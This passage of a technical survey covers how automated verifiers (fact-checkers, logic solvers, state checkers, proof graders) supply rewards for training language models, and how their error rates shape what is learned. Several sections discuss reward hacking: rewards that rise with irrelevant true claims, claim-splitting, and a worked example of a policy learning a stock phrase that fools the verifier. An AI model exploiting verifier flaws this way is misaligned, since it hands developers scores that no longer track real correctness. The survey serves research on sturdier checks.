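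This kind of training needs a fast checker. The researchers used VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence and took about two minutes per answer. They rebuilt it to process all of an answer's sentences at once, run its searches simultaneously and verify the claims together, which cut the time to under five seconds. With roughly 4,000 questions and four answers to each, checking the answers one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and less than a day at the new one. This parallel processing requires a lot of hardware. The checker's language models alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors.

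The evaluation is only partly independent of this checker. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims, and the original 8-billion-parameter model judged relevance. The evaluation used the original VeriScore, with its own extraction and verification models, and GPT-4o as the judge. The model therefore can't have succeeded merely by exploiting the quirks of one language model. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, so they probably share many mistakes, such as rejecting true claims when a search finds no evidence. Chen and colleagues list the lack of human checks on the results as a limitation.

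To check VeriScore, Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims from the models they had trained. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Reported precision is therefore probably too low, and the same error penalizes true claims during training. The choice of evidence also makes a large difference. Checking claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

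Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the Meta result and failed, although their attempt was much smaller than the original. They trained for 400 steps, 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision hardly changed, from 35.1% to 34.2% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.4% on general factual questions, and the answers contained fewer supported claims. They acknowledge that their result is weak evidence about the method at full scale. Of the other four methods in the same comparison, only one clearly improved on the untrained model, and it did so on one measure of precision by giving one-sentence biographies.

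They also found that Meta's reward tends to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Their short training run doesn't show that the model learned to exploit this. After training, the share of supported claims that were irrelevant fell from 12% to 11% in its biographies but rose from 20% to 25% on the general questions.

Besides adding terms to the reward, developers can stop factuality from crowding out usefulness by changing how claims and penalties are weighted. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that simply adding a hallucination penalty to the medical task reward invites reward hacking in long answers. The model's developers weight claims so that repetition affects the score less, and make the penalty's strength depend on how well the answer performs the task.

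### Checking against what the model already knows

Meta's checker searches the web for evidence on every new answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the searching before training begins. Their method, KLCF, was developed at Baidu and rewards a model for stating facts that it could already state before training. The preparation has four steps:

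1. The original model answers each training question eight times.
2. An extraction model splits the answers into claims.
3. A verifier compares each claim with Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims also serve to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates from a claim alone how likely it is to be true.

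During training, a program counts how many checklist facts each answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the same share after excluding the facts that the answer leaves out. The truthfulness model scores all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. The best version weighted recall and precision at one quarter each and truthfulness at one half, with smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

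These weights also rank the three invented answers sensibly. Suppose the checklist has ten facts, the full answer states eight of them correctly and contradicts none, and the truthfulness model makes no mistakes. The full answer then scores 0.90 and the single fact about 0.78. The irrelevant answer scores 0.50 because it covers nothing on the checklist.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-14B shows why both parts are necessary. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the original model had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. With only the truthfulness model as the factual reward, precision rose to 0.72 but recall fell to 0.37. With only the checklist, recall rose to 0.68 and precision fell to 0.42. With both, recall was 0.68 and precision was 0.55. Because the combined reward needs no searches during training, it scored an answer in about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for a parallel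 version of VeriScore, though it required a one-time preparation of 20 hours.

Unlike Meta's count of supported claims, the checklist can show that an answer omits a particular fact, but only if the original model stated that fact in at least one of its eight attempts. Undecided claims enter neither the checklist nor the truthfulness model's training data. If the trained model makes such a claim, the truthfulness model has to judge it without evidence, and a plausible invention may score well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the original model's knowledge as the standard could reinforce its mistakes, although the comparison with Wikipedia should remove many of them. The method is not meant to teach the model new facts.

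### Paying for each true claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) again uses web evidence, but its method, CURE, has the model reason about a question and then write a list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. After the model has learned this format, training improves the confidence scores first and then the claims.

For the confidence stage, Liu and Wang use VeriScore to find claims whose confidence doesn't match the verdict. Another language model corrects the confidence and the reasoning behind it but leaves the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the original model to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions contain the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence.

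The next stage uses GRPO with the reward

R = Σ (z − ε)

where the sum runs over the claims, z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, and ε is a fixed cost, set at 0.6. A supported claim therefore earns 0.4 and an unsupported one loses 0.6. If a claim has a probability p of being supported, including it changes the expected reward by p − 0.6, so it pays to include claims that are more than 60% likely to pass. An answer that a language model considers irrelevant, unverifiable or inconsistent with its own reasoning receives −1 whatever its claims. Under this rule, the single safe fact earns 0.4, the full answer earns 6.0 and the irrelevant one −1, provided that the relevance check works. Without that check, the irrelevant answer would earn 16.

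The stages are separate because training both abilities together made the model overconfident. When Liu and Wang added a Brier score to the reward for each claim, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. The Brier score favours accurate probabilities, but the incentive was weak. If 84% of claims are true, a model that gives every claim 0.95 loses only about 0.01 per claim compared with one that gives every claim 0.84, while turning a false claim into a true one gains one point. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in which claims are true outweigh differences in calibration. On one benchmark, the joint method's AUC-ROC was at most 0.62, against 0.67 for separate stages. In the final stage, Liu and Wang also exclude the confidence scores from the reward's updates, so that training on the claims doesn't directly change them.

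CURE's precision was 65.9% on biographies and 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions about specific topics. Liu and Wang compare these figures with the 47.1% and 79.4% reported for Meta's model, but the two studies measured precision differently. CURE lists its own claims, so the checker doesn't have to extract them. The same untrained Llama model scored 45.7% on biographies in Liu and Wang's study and 25.9% in Meta's. Relative to each study's starting point, CURE gained almost as much as Meta's model on biographies (20.2 points against 21.2) and less on LongFact (15.7 against 19.4).

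CURE relies on VeriScore for its labels, so, like LoVeC, it can't detect its fact-checker's mistakes. A fixed reward per claim also counts trivial and essential facts equally, and splitting one true claim into two doubles the reward. Training rewards only the list of claims, so it doesn't cover errors introduced when the model rewrites the list as prose.

### Checking the steps of the reasoning

The rewards described so far mostly apply to the whole answer. Process supervision rewards individual steps instead, because a model can reach a correct answer through false statements. For example, *FARCA* (2026) scores how well evidence supports each fact in the reasoning, weights the scores by reliability, and adds their average to a reward for the final answer.

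Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, use a signal that takes much less computation. Their method, CorVer, checks only how often the subject and object of a sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. A small model picks out the two, and a program looks up the count. A sentence receives −0.2 if they never appear together, −0.1 for one to four occurrences, 0 for five to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. One model's output gave the postcode of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777. The correct code is 11779, and no Wikipedia passage contains both the town and 11777, so CorVer gave the sentence −0.2, whereas GPT-4o-mini accepted it.

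The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand to see how well the counts predict whether a sentence is correct. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The counts are informative, but they penalize many true sentences about obscure subjects and reward some false ones about familiar subjects.

Fan and colleagues therefore combine it with an answer key, which adds 2 for a correct final answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 66.2%. It reached only 59.6% without the counts and 59.0% without the answer key, so most of the gain came from using both. Accuracy rose for all six models tested on all five benchmarks. Training took less than a fifth as long as with a similar method that compares each sentence with evidence.

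The reasoning itself improved much less. On another set of questions, the share of supported facts in the same model's reasoning rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, although the model also stated more facts.

CorVer gives the same reward to statements that connect the same two things in different ways, such as "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" and "Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo." Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by also searching for the words that express the relation, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66.2% to 61.3%, perhaps because Wikipedia often expresses the same relation in other words. The answer key can correct some of these mistakes in training, but only for questions with a known short answer. An essay or a biography would have no such key, so the reward would depend on the counts alone.

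## Checking reasoning by executing it

A text can cite correct facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A program can easily catch some of these mistakes by carrying out the reasoning step itself. The checker translates part of the argument into code, a database query, a logical formula or a formal proof, runs it, and compares the result with the text.

To check the sentence "Revenue rose from 40 to 46 million, or 15%," a language model extracts the three numbers and a program computes (46 − 40)/40 = 0.15. This confirms the inference, that the percentage is right if the two amounts are. The amounts themselves are premises, and a fact-checker still has to retrieve evidence for them. If revenue actually rose to 44 million, the increase was only 10% and the sentence is false.

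### Calculations and programs of questions

Calculations are the easiest part of an argument to execute, but the translator still has to choose the right formula. For a rise from 40 to 46 million, dividing the increase by 46 instead of 40 gives 13% instead of 15%. If a profit margin rises from 40% to 46%, "up 15%" is correct as a relative change but wrong as a change in percentage points, which is 6. The checker also needs a rule for rounding, because a rise from 40 to 45.9 million is 14.75%, which most readers would accept as 15% but a test for exact equality would reject. According to *VeryTrace* (2026), methods that check reasoning by running code have remained specialized to arithmetic.

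ProgramFC, a fact-checker from 2023, used programs for claims that depend on several facts. A language model writes a short program whose commands call other models. One command answers a question, another judges whether a simple statement is true, and ordinary logic combines the results. For the earlier example "The founder of Acme was born in France", the program could have three lines:

1. Ask who founded Acme and store the answer, Mira.
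2. Judge the statement "Mira was born in France".
3. Return that verdict.

If the claim covered two founders, the program would check two statements and return "true" only if both were true. A reader can see how the program reached its verdict and which call went wrong. But only the step that combines the results is exact, because models answer the questions and judge the statements. If a program makes three calls that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

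### Translating each step into logic

Many arguments involve rules instead of arithmetic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's chain of thought by translating each step into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "every child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies". It then uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To test whether a step follows, the solver looks for a situation in which everything established so far is true and the step is false. If none exists, the step follows.

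Their example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The reasoning has four steps:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." Nothing is established yet, so a language model looks for a supporting premise and finds one in the question.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." The solver can't derive this, because nothing connects a person's age with the year of birth. The model adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows.
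3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The source document has a broader rule for children under 21, from which the solver derives this one.
4. "Charlie qualifies." This follows from the other steps.

A failed step is labelled a contradiction if the established statements rule it out, ungrounded if the model can't find premises that would make it follow, and untranslatable if the logic can't express it. If the second step had been "at most 15", it would be ungrounded, because the premise about ages only limits Charlie to at most 18, so he could be 15 or younger. Feng and colleagues say the solver would have found a contradiction with that premise, but it would need a minimum age above 15 to do so.

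Without the added premises, no more than 3.3% of the chains passed on any of three benchmarks. The table gives the results with premises. The last column is derived from the reported overall accuracy.

| Benchmark | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
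| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, where the text supplies the rules, passing the check is good evidence that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions it is only weak evidence, because chains that failed the check led to correct answers nearly as often as chains that passed. The check may still have found bad reasoning behind some of those correct answers, but these figures don't measure that.

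Feng and colleagues also let the model revise its reasoning after seeing the errors. When it used only the solver's feedback, the share of chains that passed verification rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the accuracy of the answers changed by only −1.7 to +1.4 points.

The solver does not check whether premises are true. If the model adds the premise "the sky is purple" and a step follows from it, the step passes. Feng and colleagues therefore have another language model assess the premises, so this part of the check again depends on a model's judgement. That model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the benchmark.

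More recent systems check the reasoning as the model produces it. In *LogicTrack* (2026), the model proposes one step at a time and can use each step that passes as a premise for later ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) inserts a formal version of each step and the verifier's result into the chain, so the model can respond to an error message before it continues. Catching a mistake early keeps it from affecting the rest of the argument, but a bad formal translation can also lead correct reasoning into error.

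### Checking answers against a written policy

A company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds or admission fees already has most of the premises in a policy document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, November 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial Amazon service built for this situation. A language model translates the policy into logical rules once, and experts can inspect and correct them. When the chatbot answers a question, models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

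One of their examples shows why a solver can do this better than a model. A park charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can also pay up to half of the admission with credits, which they buy in blocks of five at $0.60 per dollar of credit, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

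Without credits, the discount reduces the price to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50 and the tax brings it to $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right. With credits, the smaller discount and the fee give a price of $38.125, but the visitor can pay $15 of this with credits that cost $9. The total is then $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer could be true but didn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had accepted the answer as valid.

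The service has a reported soundness of 99.4%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not false acceptances, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. They tested 563 answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. The service accepted the answer in 179 decisions. Ten of these acceptances (5.6%) were wrong, a false positive rate of 1.8%. When the answer was correct, the service accepted it in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 14.9%. It withheld approval in 89% of all decisions, either because it found the answer wrong or because it left the answer undecided.

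An and colleagues defend this measure by saying that their customers want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. An answer that doesn't pass can go back to the chatbot for revision or go to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%.

The comparison with language models that simply give a verdict is less favourable to logic than the headline figure suggests.

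| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of acceptances that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| Logic, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Logic, three translations, all agreeing | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |

With a single translation, the service made almost the same trade-off as the panel of judges. Requiring three translations to agree removed nearly two thirds of the false acceptances, but also nearly half of the correct ones. The logical method also has the advantage of giving a person something to check, either the rules behind a verdict or a counterexample like the one with the park credits.

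Human review of the rules seems to help. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the number of correct answers accepted from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced false acceptances from two to none. The test was small, and the reviewers had run some of the same cases while they corrected the rules.

### When the translation is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that the solver, like Lean's kernel, checks only the formal statement, so it may prove something that isn't in the text. For example, an early part of the airline's policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later part lists exceptions. The translator turned the early part into a rule without exceptions, so when somebody asked about a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, one rule allowed the refund and another forbade it.

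That error came to light because the two rules contradicted each other, but many other errors produce a consistent formula. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a checklist of such errors, among them reversed implications, negations that apply to the wrong part of a sentence, wrong numbers, and possibilities translated as facts. If "the drug may cause headaches" becomes "the drug causes headaches", a solver can correctly derive conclusions that the original sentence doesn't support.

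Translation errors can make a verifier too strict or too lenient. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The textbook statement assumes, without saying so, that the set isn't empty. A translation that omits this condition is false because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The verifier would therefore reject every proof of it. A translation that adds an assumption can let a proof of an easier theorem pass. In a pilot study in the same paper, 19% of the translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Comparing a translation with a benchmark's reference version isn't always reliable either, since *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found references that state a different proposition from the text.

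*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may silently choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement, and describes a system that screens requirements for ambiguity before translating them.

The usual reply to the objection is to translate the text several times and compare the results. The comparison can be exact because a solver can show that "not every request is valid" and "some request is invalid" are equivalent. If two translations differ in meaning, the solver can produce a situation in which one is true and the other false. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that uses a language model to choose which translation fits the text, given such a situation.

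Another version of this approach translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed, according to a separate language-model check. A failure therefore suggests that the meaning changed in translation. But if the first translation is wrong and the next two preserve its meaning, the formulas will match and the test will miss the error.

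Agreement between translators has a similar limit. Suppose each of three translators misreads 10% of sentences. If their mistakes are independent, all three misread the same sentence only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each translator's mistakes come from sentences that mislead all of them, all three misread at least 5% of sentences, and adding more translators of the same kind won't lower the rate below 5%.

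In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) measured how often agreement between translations fails. For 20 security requirements at Amazon, they grouped equivalent translations and chose the largest group. In five cases, experts judged the result unsafe because the formula allowed something the requirement forbids.

Their alternative arranges the translations from strict to lenient. For example, "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean that both sides must present certificates, or only that a request must carry some valid credential. The method starts with a strict translation that satisfies the requirement. It then asks a language model whether the extra cases allowed by the next, more lenient translation also satisfy the requirement, and stops if the answer is no. If the model wrongly answers "no", the rule stays stricter than necessary, but a wrong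 "yes" can let a violation through.

All 20 results were safe. When the same model judged each translation as a whole, without this ordering, the result was unsafe in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every translation. The smaller questions evidently helped, but the method still relies on a model to answer them. On 152 further requirements, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe results, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged, so there may be more.

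### Checking the final state

When a task changes something in a computer, the checker can ignore the reasoning and look at the result. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a model from Tencent that operates a computer through its screen, and a process for building the checkers used to train it. A checker is a program R that inspects the state of the computer and returns 0 for failure or 1 for success. It must meet two conditions:

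R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference state) = 1

A checker must reject the starting state, which is the computer before the model has done anything, and accept a reference state in which the task is complete. The first condition catches checkers that reward doing nothing, and the second catches checkers that reject a known solution.

Suppose the task is to rename the file "report" to "final" and keep its contents. A checker that tests only whether the folder contains a file fails the first condition, because it would pass before the file is renamed. A checker that tests for a file named "finished" fails the second, because it would reject a correct rename. A checker that tests only for a file named "final" meets both conditions, but it would also accept an empty file with that name.

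Tencent's researchers recognize this weakness. A checker and a reference solution can both overlook the same error, so they add two tests for each checker. One changes a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, such as the empty file, which the checker should reject. The other constructs a different valid result, which it should accept. Attempts by real models reveal further faults, and a repaired checker has to pass all the tests again. The same tests would be useful for a fact-checker, using an accurate biography with one date changed and an equally accurate biography written differently.

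Writing these programs by hand is slow. Experts needed several hours for each task and its checker in MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that involve files, databases and websites. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this work. One model uses the instruction and the starting state to create examples of correct, incorrect and almost correct results. A second model writes a checker and revises it until the checker sorts these examples well enough.

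For 30 file tasks, the models created 141 examples, and the checkers agreed with the experts' programs on all of them. This was a fairly easy test, since the models had revised the checkers using these same examples. On 122 results that other models later produced while attempting the tasks, the checkers agreed with the experts' programs 113 times, wrongly accepting three results and wrongly rejecting six.

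The checkers were accurate enough to serve as fitness functions in a search for better instructions for the model. According to the experts' programs, GLM-5.2 went from solving 6 of 30 tasks to solving 18, and Claude went from 27 to 30. The three false acceptances all came from GLM-5.2. The system compared each wrong result with a correct one from Claude, turned the difference into new examples and revised the checker, which removed all three.

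However, the experts' programs had already identified the three mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that a system can find its own false positives without a trusted verifier. A checker is also limited to what it can observe. For three of 21 database tasks, the system couldn't build a checker because the available tools didn't adequately show whether the task had succeeded. Similarly, a program can confirm that a model saved a report in the right folder, but not that the report's argument is sound.

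### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, with formulas and many omitted steps. A model can grade such a proof without translating it into a formal language, but the grade lacks the certainty of a proof checker's result.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) summarizes the design of DeepSeekMath-V2, which was released in November 2025. A verifier model grades proofs against an explicit rubric and has to identify the problems it finds, and a second check looks for problems the verifier has invented. The second check matters because the verifier could give a bad proof the right low grade for the wrong reason, and a model revising the proof in response might change a sound step and leave the real error in place. The system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam competition, where the best human score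 was 90.

Grading is harder for new research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested several systems on ten more problems and published referee reports on the solutions.

Another option is to add a formal proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that solve, or make substantial progress on, long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an unreleased model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized them.

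A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying manuscript is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof deliberately uses the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the theorem, but it never checked the argument they had submitted.

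Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences between the manuscript and the Lean code for OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different method. Another estimate also differs in both statement and proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the manuscript's proof is wrong. But they argue that the manuscript's lemmas and arguments still need ordinary peer review, since other mathematicians may rely on them.

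## How false positives and false negatives change what is learned

Suppose a system writes answers to a question until a verifier accepts one, and then returns that answer. Let π stand for the share of the model's answers that are right (not for the policy, as in an earlier formula). Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The false positive rate is then f and the false negative rate is 1 − t. By Bayes' rule,

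P(right | accepted) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 90 of each, so half of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are right.

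Drawing more samples doesn't raise this figure, because an accepted answer is equally likely to be right whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth. In the 1% case, the verifier has a 90% chance of accepting at least one answer in 20 attempts, but an accepted answer is still wrong 92% of the time.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 for this verifier. To make 90% of the accepted answers right when the model succeeds 1% of the time, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, every accepted answer is right, and false negatives only increase the number of attempts needed. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. At the same 1% success rate, 45% of the answers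 that pass both are right, compared with 8% for one verifier.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on two sets of simple Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests showed which of the accepted programs were right. Weaker models produced false positives at a higher rate. For some of them, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The formula predicts such a difference even if f is the same for every model, because a weaker model has a lower π. The models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to newer ones too. The measured rates depend on the larger test sets being correct, and such tests sometimes reject valid programs, as an earlier section mentioned.

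The same researchers also penalized wrong programs. A right program scored 1, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

An invented example shows why extra attempts can do harm. Suppose the model is right half the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. With the verifier above, the average score per task is 0.16 after one attempt and 0.23 after three, then falls until it is slightly negative. The answers accepted early are mostly right answers to easy tasks. The tasks still open after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where an accepted answer is usually wrong.

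Developers who train a model on accepted answers face the same limit, because their data set contains the same share of wrong answers.

### Random errors in a training reward

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a much less reliable verifier, provided that its mistakes are random. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the expected noisy reward is

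tr + f(1 − r) = f + (t − f)r

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 to 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), and 0 to the rest, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the fraction of the policy's answers that are right. If the policy improves from 10% right answers to 20%, its average reward rises from 0.18 to 0.26.

The constant f is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answers score above average. The remaining term is the true reward multiplied by t − f. As long as t is greater than f, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier, but is smaller. If t equals f, the verdicts carry no information, and if t is less than f, training makes the policy worse. This result is exact for simple policy-gradient methods but approximate for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

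Rewarding wrong answers at random doesn't teach the policy to give them, because every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. A particular wrong answer may be rewarded in one update, but over many updates its reward averages 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a right answer.

That averaging can take a long time. If the policy is right 1% of the time and writes eight answers to each prompt, about 8% of these groups of eight contain a right answer, while 57% contain a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Most updates with any signal then reinforce mistakes, and learning depends on those mistakes cancelling out.

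Selection depends on the ratio t/f, but the average training signal depends on the difference t − f, where t is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts half of the right answers and one in 1,000 wrong ones is excellent for selection, because when the model is right 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are right. But its t − f is only 0.499, so its average training signal is weaker than that of a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for which t − f is 0.8.

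All of this assumes that the verifier's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of answers that open with a stock phrase, right or wrong, and treats all other answers as before. A policy that is right 30% of the time earns 0.34 on average without the phrase and 0.95 with it. Even perfect accuracy without the phrase would earn 0.9. Training therefore favours the phrase, and once every answer contains it, t and f are both 0.95, so right and wrong answers earn the same average reward.

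Verifier errors that depend on the question are less dangerous than errors that depend on the answer, because the policy can change how it answers a question but not which question it receives. If a verifier is unreliable about chemistry, the gap between the rate at which it accepts correct answers (t) and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (f) is smaller for chemistry questions. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so training still favors correct answers on average wherever t is above f.

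### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know t and f, they can try to undo the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their backward correction solves the equation above for the true reward and replaces each verdict v, which is 0 or 1, with

(v − f) / (t − f)

In the running example, an accepted answer gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. On average, a right answer then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one earns 0. But when the denominator, t − f, is small, it magnifies the noise. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, the rewards become 5.5 and −4.5.

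The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − t and rejected ones a weight of −t, where t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Here the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. They average zero for right answers and −0.8 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

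Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections. It subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any constant a correction adds and any factor it multiplies by. For example, rewards of 1.125 and −0.125 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected values directly.

One method estimates the false negative rate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. A rule-based checker gives the verdicts, and a small language model rechecks a random 10% of the answers the checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 300, and the language model overturns 5 of the 30 rejections it reviews. By extrapolation, about 50 of the 300 rejections were wrong, so the estimated false negative rate is 50 out of 150 correct answers, or 33%. The estimate assumes that the checker's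 acceptances are right and that the language model judges the rechecked answers correctly.

The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
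| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, the corrected version was ahead for only two of the four models.

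It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from correcting the noise. The forward weight is the verdict minus t, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The correction can therefore help only through practical details, such as how training limits the size of each update. Skipping GRPO's normalization may also have helped.

Another of their experiments suggests the same. They made the verifier accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Even for the worst format, t − f was 0.35, so the theory predicts slower learning. Yet uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Errors that depend on format violate the theory's assumption, but the size of the gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs suggests that the uncorrected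 run may also have been unstable for other reasons.

### Four patterns of random noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise training could withstand without correction. They trained models on 374 MBPP problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated them on 90 others with the true tests. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The test results for each problem form a grid with one row per program and one column per test.

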